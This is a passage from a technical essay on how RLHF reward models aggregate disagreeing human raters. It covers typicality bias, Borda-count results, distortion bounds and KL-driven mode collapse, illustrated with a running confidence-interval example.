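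A rare answer overtakes a common one if its lead in quality exceeds (α + β) times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities, so the mathematics alone does not show that a better specialist answer loses. With the same α and β, an answer that the reference model gives a hundred times less often than its rival needs a lead of about 6.9 points, compared with 2.3 without the bias.

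Raters also have to notice the better answer's lead in quality. In the equation, r_true is real quality, but a reward model learns only the quality that raters perceive. In the confidence-interval example, a non-specialist who misses the flaw in the textbook formula may judge the formula and the exact method equally good. Typicality would then lead that rater to prefer the formula, even though the exact method is better. This is the most plausible way for typicality bias to harm specialist answers, and it requires raters both to miss the difference in quality and to favor familiar text.

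### The test on HelpSteer

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They calculated how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

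Raters did prefer more typical answers. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning, so it won about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

A link this consistent is unlikely to be chance, but it is less certain what it measures, because the correctness ratings also came from people. If a rater overlooked an error, a sound answer and a faulty one may have been counted as equally correct. Non-specialists overlook the most errors on specialist questions, so answers to those questions may be rated equally correct only because no rater could tell the difference.

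Helpfulness also covers more than correctness. A clear, complete and grammatical answer is more helpful than a muddled one that makes the same true claims, and a base model will usually assign it a higher probability. Some of the estimated α may therefore be a reward for good writing. However, probability tracks quality only up to a point. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of language models as writers and judges, cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls when its likelihood is very high or very low, and that human writing is not at the most probable end of the range. Raters who always preferred more typical text would end up rewarding empty repetition, so a single constant α can at best describe the middle of the range.

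Zhang and colleagues also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets, and the models gave the higher probability to the preferred answer about 52% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test because it doesn't hold correctness constant, and a base model with any knowledge of the subject should give the higher probability to better answers somewhat more often than chance. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one of the datasets, and another mixed several kinds of labels, so the figures don't measure only human preferences.

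Even if the estimate of 0.57 is sound, it can't go directly into the formula for γ, because the researchers fitted it to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the sum over all the answer's tokens. With β at 0.1, inserting 0.57 unchanged would give a γ of 6.7, enough to wipe out nearly all variety. But for two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the sum, which gives a γ of only about 1.03. That is still enough to matter, because an answer whose log-probability is higher by 0.1 per token would gain a factor of about 1.8 over its rival. The test supports the claim that α is positive but doesn't measure how strongly real tuning sharpens a model.

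The theory's prediction about length also depends on whether it uses the average or the sum. Each additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so raters who preferred high total probability would prefer short answers. In the data on length below, however, raters usually prefer longer ones.

Finally, the test treats all raters alike. A base model's probabilities reflect what is common in its training text, but a statistician has read different things from a student and may find the exact interval familiar. Fully supporting the complaint would require estimating α separately for specialists and non-specialists on the same questions.

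### Asking for several answers at once

If typicality bias only shifts probability toward common answers, the model should still be able to produce less common ones. Zhang and colleagues propose eliciting them through "verbalized sampling", in which the user asks for several answers along with their probabilities. In the paper's illustration, five separate requests for a joke about coffee produce the same pun about a mugged coffee each time, while one request for five jokes with probabilities produces five different ones. Their explanation is that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a well-worn joke, but the most typical response to a request for a set of jokes is a varied set.

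The researchers compared this method with direct requests and with requests for a plain list, collecting 30 answers per prompt with each method. They scored diversity from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers that were less similar in meaning. The scores below are averages over several models.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
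| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, but improved the diversity scores by only 6% to 20% over a plain list. People who rated the dissimilarity of pairs of jokes on a four-point scale also found little difference between plain lists (2.93) and verbalized sampling's lists with probabilities (3.01), though the difference was larger for poems and stories.

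Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, later found no consistent advantage from asking for probabilities. They asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o to list all possible answers to a question, with or without probabilities, and measured coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the best possible total. On 23 simple questions with a fixed set of correct answers, such as naming a country in North America, 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 89.8% without probabilities and 84.3% with them. Llama's coverage was about the same either way (88.6% and 89.8%). On a set of open-ended questions, both models did slightly worse with probabilities. The wording that Zhang and colleagues had proposed also did not beat the best plain request. Zhang and colleagues had reported that larger models benefit more from their method, so a model larger than the two in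 this comparison might still gain something. But most of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers in one reply.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The study asked GPT-4o to make random draws from known distributions, such as the numbers 1 to 5 with equal chances, and measured what share of the probability was misplaced. With one draw per request, the share was between 30% and 60% on four tasks. With five draws in one list, and no mention of probabilities, it fell to 20% or less on all four. The study attributes the drop to GPT-4o writing a list with the right proportions instead of drawing at random. A varied list shows that a model can still produce the alternatives, but not how likely it is to give each one when asked once.

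Tuning thus leaves at least some alternatives in the model, as expected from a formula in which no finite reward can reduce a probability to zero. Prompts may not bring out all of them. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that replaces some of a tuned model's layers with their pre-tuning versions. On open-ended questions, this produced additional correct answers even when the researchers were already using verbalized sampling.

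None of this confirms that typicality bias caused the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling also increases the diversity of output from models that have had only supervised fine-tuning, before any rater has compared their answers. The method helps regardless of what causes the repetition.

Asking for several answers is only a partial remedy for specialist questions. Someone who asks for five ways to calculate a confidence interval may well find the exact method among them, but then has to recognise it. Liu and colleagues also found that single answers scored higher on average than listed ones, and that quality fell as a list went on. In one comparison, answers in a full list were about a third as long as answers given singly. Answers that short could leave out qualifications that a specialist answer depends on.

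### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Raters may be responding to features that are easier to see than a text's probability under a base model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared preferred and rejected answers in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. People also favoured bold type, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4, acting as judge on other datasets, generally favoured such features more strongly than people did.

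A longer answer often contains more information, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake. To try to separate form from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while leaving the rest of the content as it was. For example, a sentence saying that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because rewriting can change other things by accident, they compared each exaggerated version with a second rewrite that removed the exaggeration, so that both had been through the same process. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and several reward models scored them.

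Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People were slightly less likely to choose responses with padding and needless jargon, while the reward model was more likely to choose them. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. For lists, they differed on only about 15%, because people liked lists too.

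The reward models may have learned these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. Ordinary answers with these features are often good for other reasons. If a reward model detects lists more easily than sound reasoning, it can predict many of the raters' choices by giving answers with lists a higher score, but it will also give them a higher score when the list adds nothing.

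Very little data can create such a habit. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed all examples with lists from a dataset, then added comparisons in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists over otherwise identical answers rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of examples with bold type raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A small group of raters with a strong and consistent taste could therefore influence a reward model far out of proportion to their number, at least on features where the other raters' choices provide no information.

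More recent reward models still give higher scores to longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, even though developers had trained some of the models to avoid this bias. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cautions that some of the correlation reflects real information and would remain in a perfect reward model. It cites one finding that scores rise with length when the extra words add content, and another that the increase levels off after about 100 tokens.

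These features only partly fit a preference for familiar text. Vague answers are often typical ones, since general statements suit many questions, and reward models favour vagueness more than people do. This would hurt specialist answers, whose value often lies in an exact figure or condition. But reward models also favour jargon, which is unfamiliar to most readers. Like the confident tone discussed earlier, jargon is rewarded for sounding expert, so it could help a specialist's answer but would help an empty imitation just as much.

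Specialists share some of these tastes. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. It measured how strongly each set of judgements favoured a given trait, on a scale from −1 to 1. For greater length, the two expert sets scored 0.30 and 0.32, both non-expert sets 0.37, and GPT-4 Turbo 0.38. For more structured formatting, the expert sets scored 0.22 and 0.23, the non-expert sets 0.25 and 0.26, and GPT-4 Turbo 0.29. These figures don't show why anyone chose the longer answer, and experts may have done so because it contained more of what they were looking for. But if length and formatting do mislead raters, replacing non-experts with experts would weaken the effect by only about 12% to 16% on these figures.

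## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

Specialists and non-specialists may share a taste for long answers, but they pull in opposite directions in the confidence-interval example. There, eight non-specialists each choose G, the textbook formula, with probability 0.7, and two specialists each choose S, the exact interval, with probability 0.95. If all ten judge equally often, G's share of the picks is:

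0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57

The Bradley–Terry model converts that share into a reward gap of ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28, in favour of G. The specialists are outvoted even though they are nearly certain, because each pick counts once however sure the rater is. If they chose S every time, G would still get 56% of the picks.

Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the result, though. S wins if the non-specialists choose G less than about 61% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.6125 + 0.01 = 0.5. If they chose G 59% of the time, like the lean toward more typical answers in the HelpSteer data, G would get 48% of the picks and S would narrowly win. But non-specialists may lean further toward a familiar formula, and one rater in five may overstate the share of statisticians. With one specialist among twenty raters, G wins if the others choose it just over 52% of the time.

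### One score for raters who differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what happens when a developer fits one reward to people who want or believe different things. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. Examples include the rater's profession, her income, her mood and the instructions she was following.

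They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count of an answer a is the probability that raters prefer a to another answer b, averaged over all the answers b that it could face:

BC(a) = (1/number of answers) · Σ P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. If the model predicts too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score improves the fit, so at the best fit the predicted and actual totals match. Because every pair is compared equally often, an answer with more wins must then have a higher score. With only two answers, such as G and S, the Borda count gives the majority's choice.

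Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks its customers whether they like being told about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, most of the feedback will favour other content, and the chatbot will learn to mention the grant less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 point to everyone else, because it wastes their attention. Its average value is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet customers would vote against it by 80 to 20.

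The low-income students lose because comparisons record which answers raters prefer but not how strongly. The researchers show that the Borda count averages an answer's percentile across raters, meaning the share of all answers that each rater values less. A student's top answer gets the same percentile from her whether she badly needs it or only slightly prefers it to the others. Near the top or bottom of her list, large differences in value barely change the percentile.

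The fitted reward model similarly discounts the specialists' certainty in the confidence-interval example. Suppose each rater's picks follow her own Bradley–Terry scores and the specialists choose S 99% of the time. Averaging the ten raters' score gaps would then favour S by about 0.24, but the reward model averages their picks, and G still receives 56% of those.

A simulation in the same paper shows how far the two kinds of average can diverge. The researchers numbered the answers from 0 to 1. All raters valued an answer below 0.8 at its own number. Half of them valued an answer above 0.8 at twice its number, and the other half thought it worthless. The divisive answers were therefore worth the most on average, but their Borda counts were between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with nearly 0.9 for the best of the others. The fitted scores followed the Borda counts closely. An exact interval could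 be divisive if it is very useful to people who can follow it and useless to everyone else.

The researchers also trained reward models on comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, where one set of raters looked for helpful replies and another for harmless ones. They then tested the models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness data did so 3.7% of the time. One trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, a mixture that neither group of raters wanted.

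Even with pooling, the fitted scores rank answers by their average utility (the benefit people get from them) if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently. In other cases, no algorithm can be sure of finding that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring extreme preferences may be desirable, since a model that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

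### How a compromise can beat the favourite

With three or more answers, the Borda winner may not be the one that most raters like best. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but these are the head-to-head results:

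| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins because everyone prefers it to green, while two people put blue last. Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the raters compared them with, even ones that had no chance of winning.

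This example counts against the complaint in its simplest form, in which pooling rewards whatever the majority likes most. It also suggests how specialists could influence the result without winning. Suppose a third answer, C, adds a warning and a rough upper limit to the textbook formula. Non-specialists slightly prefer the plain formula, choosing C over G 45% of the time, but choose C over S 65% of the time. Specialists choose C over G 90% of the time and over S 30% of the time. In the pooled data, C beats G with 54% of the picks and S with 58%, so it gets the highest reward although neither group likes it best. I.e., the pooled winner is an answer that a statistician could accept. (These figures are invented.)

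Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red's victory a defect. They recommend maximal lotteries, a voting rule that selects a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head votes. In the colour example, it always picks blue. The rule protects majorities, so it wouldn't help a minority of specialists. If G and S were the only answers, it would always pick G.

### What pooling can cost the average user

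The student-aid case shows that pooling can reduce the average benefit to users, but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst possible loss. They compare the model a given method produces with the best model a developer could train if everyone's utilities were known. Distortion is the best model's average utility divided by the produced model's, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get as little as half the benefit they could have had.

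The analysis assumes that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers according to a Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log-odds of choosing the first equal c times the difference between that user's values for the two. The constant c is the same for all users and measures how consistently they choose the answer they value more. At c = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The main results also assume that data is unlimited, that each prompt is treated separately, and that the tuned model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

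If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) · (1 + e^−c) / (1 − e^−c)

when there are many possible answers. That is about 1.08 at c = 1, 2.5 at c = 5 and 5 at c = 10. The proof describes a population in which comparisons conceal the best answer. For a version with numbers, let c be 5 and suppose that 20% of users value answer X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value X at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses X, and the majority chooses against it about 62% of the time. Together they choose X in almost exactly half of its comparisons. (A tiny change in the size of the minority makes it exactly half.) All the other answers also win half of their comparisons with one another, so the data look like coin tosses. Yet X is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others only 0.08. A developer could only guess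 which answer was X.

The bound gets worse as raters become more consistent, because their inconsistency carries information about how much they care. Raters are more likely to choose the answer they like less when the two answers are close in value. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that this information disappears when everyone always picks their favourite.

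That bound applies to every method. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues also found a population in which distortion grows exponentially with c. Raters compare three answers, and nearly all the comparisons involve one that the reference model almost never writes. The KL limit keeps the tuned model from using that answer, which leaves the other two. Their scores mostly reflect comparisons with the unavailable answer, and one scores slightly higher because a tiny minority loves it. The tuned model gives that answer, even though the majority gets no benefit from it and some from the other. This worst case for RLHF is the reverse of what critics fear, because a very small group's favourite wins.

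Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss comes from the data rather than from RLHF itself. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They analyse RLHF with rewards clipped to a limited range. Over a representative range of penalties for moving away from the reference model, they find that distortion grows roughly in proportion to c × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the reference model's output. For a hundredfold mismatch, that logarithm is only 4.6. If the frequencies match, distortion grows in proportion to c, which is the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor.

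A developer can nearly meet this condition by having raters compare fresh answers from the reference model. Comparisons of other models' answers may be much further from it. The paper's lay summary describes the model produced under matched frequencies as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. That description is generous, because the unavoidable factor of 2.5 at c = 5 still applies in the worst case.

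Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons in which each person always chose the coffee they had rated higher. Under that assumption, the theory puts no limit on distortion. They trained on these comparisons with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that approximates maximal lotteries. When they grouped people by traits such as age and coffee expertise, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. Choosing among four coffees is much narrower than choosing among a chatbot's possible answers, but the result is a reason not to treat the bounds as forecasts.

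### A useful strategy that never comes first

In the results so far, the problem comes from disagreement among raters. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that comparisons can mislead even when all raters agree and make no mistakes. They assume that a model acquires a fixed set of answering strategies before tuning, and that tuning teaches it when to use each one. The model can't always identify which strategy suits a question, so it has to apply the same one to many questions, which the analysis treats as voters.

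Suppose there are three strategies and three questions that the model can't tell apart. The numbers below fit the paper's example:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

A strategy gets two points for coming first on a question and one for coming second. R is the most useful strategy overall, but it never comes first, and P beats it on two of the three questions. P wins those two narrowly and fails completely on the third, but the comparisons don't record the size of these differences.

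A statistician's habit of checking whether a formula applies before using it is a strategy like R. On most questions the formula applies and the check only makes the answer longer, so a well-informed rater could fairly prefer an answer without it. But with 0 successes in 20 trials, the check prevents a useless answer. Raters who judge each answer correctly could therefore still train a model to drop the habit. For specialist questions, this possibility is more worrying than specialists simply being outvoted, because hiring specialists as raters would not remove it.

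Zhao and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can avoid this problem in general. For any pretrained model, there is some set of utilities for which the tuned model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The result requires far more possible questions than strategies, which is realistic. Like distortion, though, it describes a worst case.

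The paper's evidence from actual answers is weaker. The researchers chose two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one in which the model went back over its steps and one in which it didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. It's unclear whether people would choose the same way. Since both answers were correct, it was reasonable to prefer the shorter one each time. According to the theory, reasonable choices like these are how a model loses a useful habit.

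### How often raters disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often raters disagreed about which of two answers was better in two collections of human judgements. Raters disagreed on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures exclude pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred one answer and at least one other strongly preferred the alternative.

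The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair could have several causes, and these were the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
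| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects what individual people like rather than mistakes by raters. On this evidence, disagreements don't usually involve a specialist being outvoted by people who missed an error. However, the requests came mostly from ordinary use, and errors may cause more of the disagreement on specialist questions. The method also can't detect errors that all the raters missed, because those produce no disagreement. When raters did disagree, the researchers could list an error as the cause only if they noticed it themselves.

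They next compared how reward models treated pairs that divided the raters and pairs that did not. Developers often record only the majority's verdict on each pair, which discards any disagreement before training begins. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained this way on MultiPref gave its preferred answer an average winning probability of 0.79 on pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and 0.66 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. Training on every rater's judgement lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58. With either kind of training, the reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on undivided ones.

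The problem is worse than the calculation for G and S suggests. A model that fitted a 57–43 split exactly would prefer G only slightly, but recording majority verdicts strengthens that preference. If five raters drawn at random from that pool judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, G wins 63% of the time, and the reward gap rises from 0.28 to 0.53. A real reward model must also predict votes on answers it has never seen. If it has learned that longer answers usually win, it may strongly favour the longer answer in a pair that divided raters.

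### Taste and fact

The dispute between G and S has a correct side, unlike a disagreement about length or colour, because an interval from 0 to 0 is wrong whoever is asking. The non-specialists in the example want a valid interval just as the specialists do, but many of them don't see that G fails to provide one. Theories of voting mostly deal with disagreements that have no correct side. Dai and Fleisig (2024) note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that voting theorists designed their axioms, such as the requirement that a majority's first choice should win, for decisions without an obvious "ground truth".

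The Borda result applies to questions of fact too, because it depends only on how often raters choose each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational and noisy choices as hidden context. Their conditions for a correct ranking also apply if we treat each rater's utility as an estimate of how good the answer is. Collecting more votes from the same mix of raters doesn't correct a bias that most of them share. In the example, a randomly chosen rater picks the right answer only 43% of the time, so a larger sample makes the wrong verdict more certain.

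The argument that a majority's favourite ought to win does not apply when the majority is mistaken about a fact. The head-to-head arithmetic still holds for G and S, but following the majority's preference no longer makes a rule better. A rule that overrides the majority may serve it better.

Distortion only partly applies to specialist questions, because it compares models by the benefits users would report if asked to score each answer. Gölz and colleagues assume that people's choices reflect those benefits. But a non-specialist may sincerely value G highly and still be harmed by using it, so a method could achieve a perfect distortion of 1 and still give the wrong interval. For the same reason, the reassuring result from Oko and colleagues covers cases where users want different things, but not cases where they misjudge what they are getting. If every user needs the same correct answer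 and can recognise it, a voting rule has no conflict of interests to resolve.

The analysis by Zhao and colleagues carries over most fully to expert raters, because it already assumes that raters judge each answer correctly. It applies equally to a panel of statisticians and a panel of students.

Many specialist questions involve both taste and fact. Under expertise, Zhang, Wang and colleagues list a disagreement over two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for someone who had overheard the term. One mentions the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other refers more simply to the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A physicist who prefers the first has no right to overrule a beginner who prefers the second, but she would have that right if the second explanation got the physics wrong.

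## How tuning turns a small majority into a near-certain answer

G, the textbook formula, gets 57% of the pooled picks, only slightly more than S, the exact interval. The tuned model may still give G far more than 57% of the time. This increase in the probability a model gives to one or a few answers is called concentration. Researchers call the extreme case mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for a peak in a distribution.

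### Reward without a penalty

In the simplest case, training maximises the average reward, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers, where 51% of raters prefer the first. A reward model that has learned this split exactly gives the first answer a score that is higher by ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. If the language model gives the first answer with probability p, its average reward is 0.04 × p plus a constant, so the reward is highest when p is 1. The model with the highest average reward therefore always gives the first answer, even though 49% of raters preferred the second.

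The same holds for any number of answers, since a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value. Xiao and colleagues call this result almost trivial, but it means that any variety left in a tuned model must come from something other than the reward, such as a penalty or stopping training early. The reward model's scores still contain the 51–49 split, which is lost during maximisation because only which score is higher matters at that step.

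### What the penalty preserves

With the KL penalty, the ideally tuned model gives each answer a share proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). The gap in reward between G and S is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so the odds in the tuned model are:

π*(G)/π*(S) = [π_ref(G)/π_ref(S)] × (0.57/0.43)^(1/β)

The reference model gives G 60% of the time, so the odds of G are 1.5. At β = 1, tuning multiplies these by the raters' odds of 1.33. The result is about 2, so the tuned model gives G 67% of the time. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds are first raised to the tenth power, which makes them about 16.8. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 25 to 1, so the tuned model gives G 96% of the time.

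Changing the reference model shows where the excess over 57% comes from. These are G's shares after tuning:

| β | Reference gives G 60% | Reference gives G 50% | Reference gives G 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 57% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 64% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 94% | 92% |

At β = 1, tuning a reference model that favoured neither answer would reproduce the raters' split exactly, so the extra 10 points come entirely from the reference model's leaning. If it leaned toward S instead, S would come out ahead even though most picks favoured G. At β = 0.1, the reference model has little effect, and the small β produces nearly all of the excess over the raters' split.

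The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A reward model that overstates how much raters agree therefore adds to the concentration. For example, if the developer keeps only the majority verdict of five raters on each pair, the gap rises from 0.28 to 0.53, and G's share at β = 0.1 rises from 96% to 99.7%. Xiao and colleagues note that adjusting β can correct for a reward model whose scores are too large or too small.

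### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues treat any mismatch between the raters' split and the tuned model's as a bias of the algorithm. They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model practically ignores a minority's preference. It can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, because the target still contains the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives G 99 times as often as S, but 70% of raters prefer S. At β = 1, the odds for G are 99 × 0.3/0.7, or about 42, so the tuned model gives G 98% of the time because the penalty outweighs the preference of a clear majority. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same family doesn't remove the bias, and they argue that stopping training early only reduces it.

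To see how lopsided reference models are, they sampled two answers per prompt for two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one of the two answers nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, since every additional token lowers an answer's probability. However, these are probabilities of exact wordings, whereas G and S in the example each stand for all the ways of explaining a method. A method can be common even if each wording of it is rare, so the measurement doesn't show that reference models are equally lopsided between methods.

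Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y|x), which is larger for answers the model rarely gives. Averaged over the model's answers, this bonus is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety. At the optimum, reward plus bonus is the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting probability between answers would raise the total. With G at 57% and S at 43%, the bonuses are 0.56 and 0.84, and the difference of 0.28 exactly cancels G's lead in reward. The tuned model therefore reproduces the raters' split, whatever probabilities the reference model gave the two answers.

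Without the reference model, though, the output became unreadable. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is per token, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. One sample repeated the word "thank" over and over. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model not trained on nonsense may give some of it high scores. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to text to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

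Xiao and colleagues measured success by how far the tuned model's relative probabilities for two sampled answers diverged from the reward model's preferences, with 0 for a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B with β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. On Llama with β = 0.1, even the best setting only lowered it from 1.53 to 1.33. In the two main comparisons, average answer length more than doubled and entropy fell (from 1.05 to 0.79 on Llama), even though the method gives a bonus for variety. The researchers think that restricting this bonus to probable text may have narrowed the output.

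They want preferences matched only on prompts that have no single correct answer. In the confidence interval example, a model that matched the raters' preferences perfectly would give users the useless interval 57% of the time. If the raters had favoured S by the same margin, matching would still give 43% of users the wrong interval, while a model that concentrated on the majority answer would give most of those users the right one.

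### Forward and reverse KL

A popular explanation of mode collapse blames the direction in which RLHF measures the distance between two distributions. Call the target distribution p and the model in training q. The KL divergence can then take two forms:

Forward: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

Reverse: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y))

The forward version averages over the answers in the target, so it becomes infinite if the model never gives one of them. Training with it tends to produce a model that covers everything, including some answers that are rare in the target. The reverse version averages over the model's own answers, so an answer the model has dropped adds nothing to the sum, however common it is in the target.

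Suppose the target splits evenly between two answers and the model always gives the first. The forward KL divergence is infinite, but the reverse is only ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that split evenly would score 0 on both, so collapsing onto one answer is the best choice only for a model that can't split evenly. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes this kind of collapse as free of penalty under reverse KL, but that is true only of the dropped answer's own term. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that the two directions can favour different solutions when the model family is not expressive enough. If the model can match the target, both divergences are smallest when it does.

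Maximising reward with the usual penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from π*, the ideally tuned model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of penalty also changes this target, so reverse KL doesn't necessarily explain why RLHF collapses, and switching to forward KL wouldn't necessarily help. The target depends on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, or when several correct answers earn the same reward, they find that the target tends to have most of its probability in one place under either direction of KL.

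On this account, a training run can collapse because it reached the target it was given. The table above is consistent with this, since the target itself gives G a probability of 96% at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA that specifies a target with several peaks instead.

A theorem seems to contradict them. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the ideally tuned model does too. Each answer's tuned probability is a positive number times an exponential, divided by a positive constant, so it can't be zero. They conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

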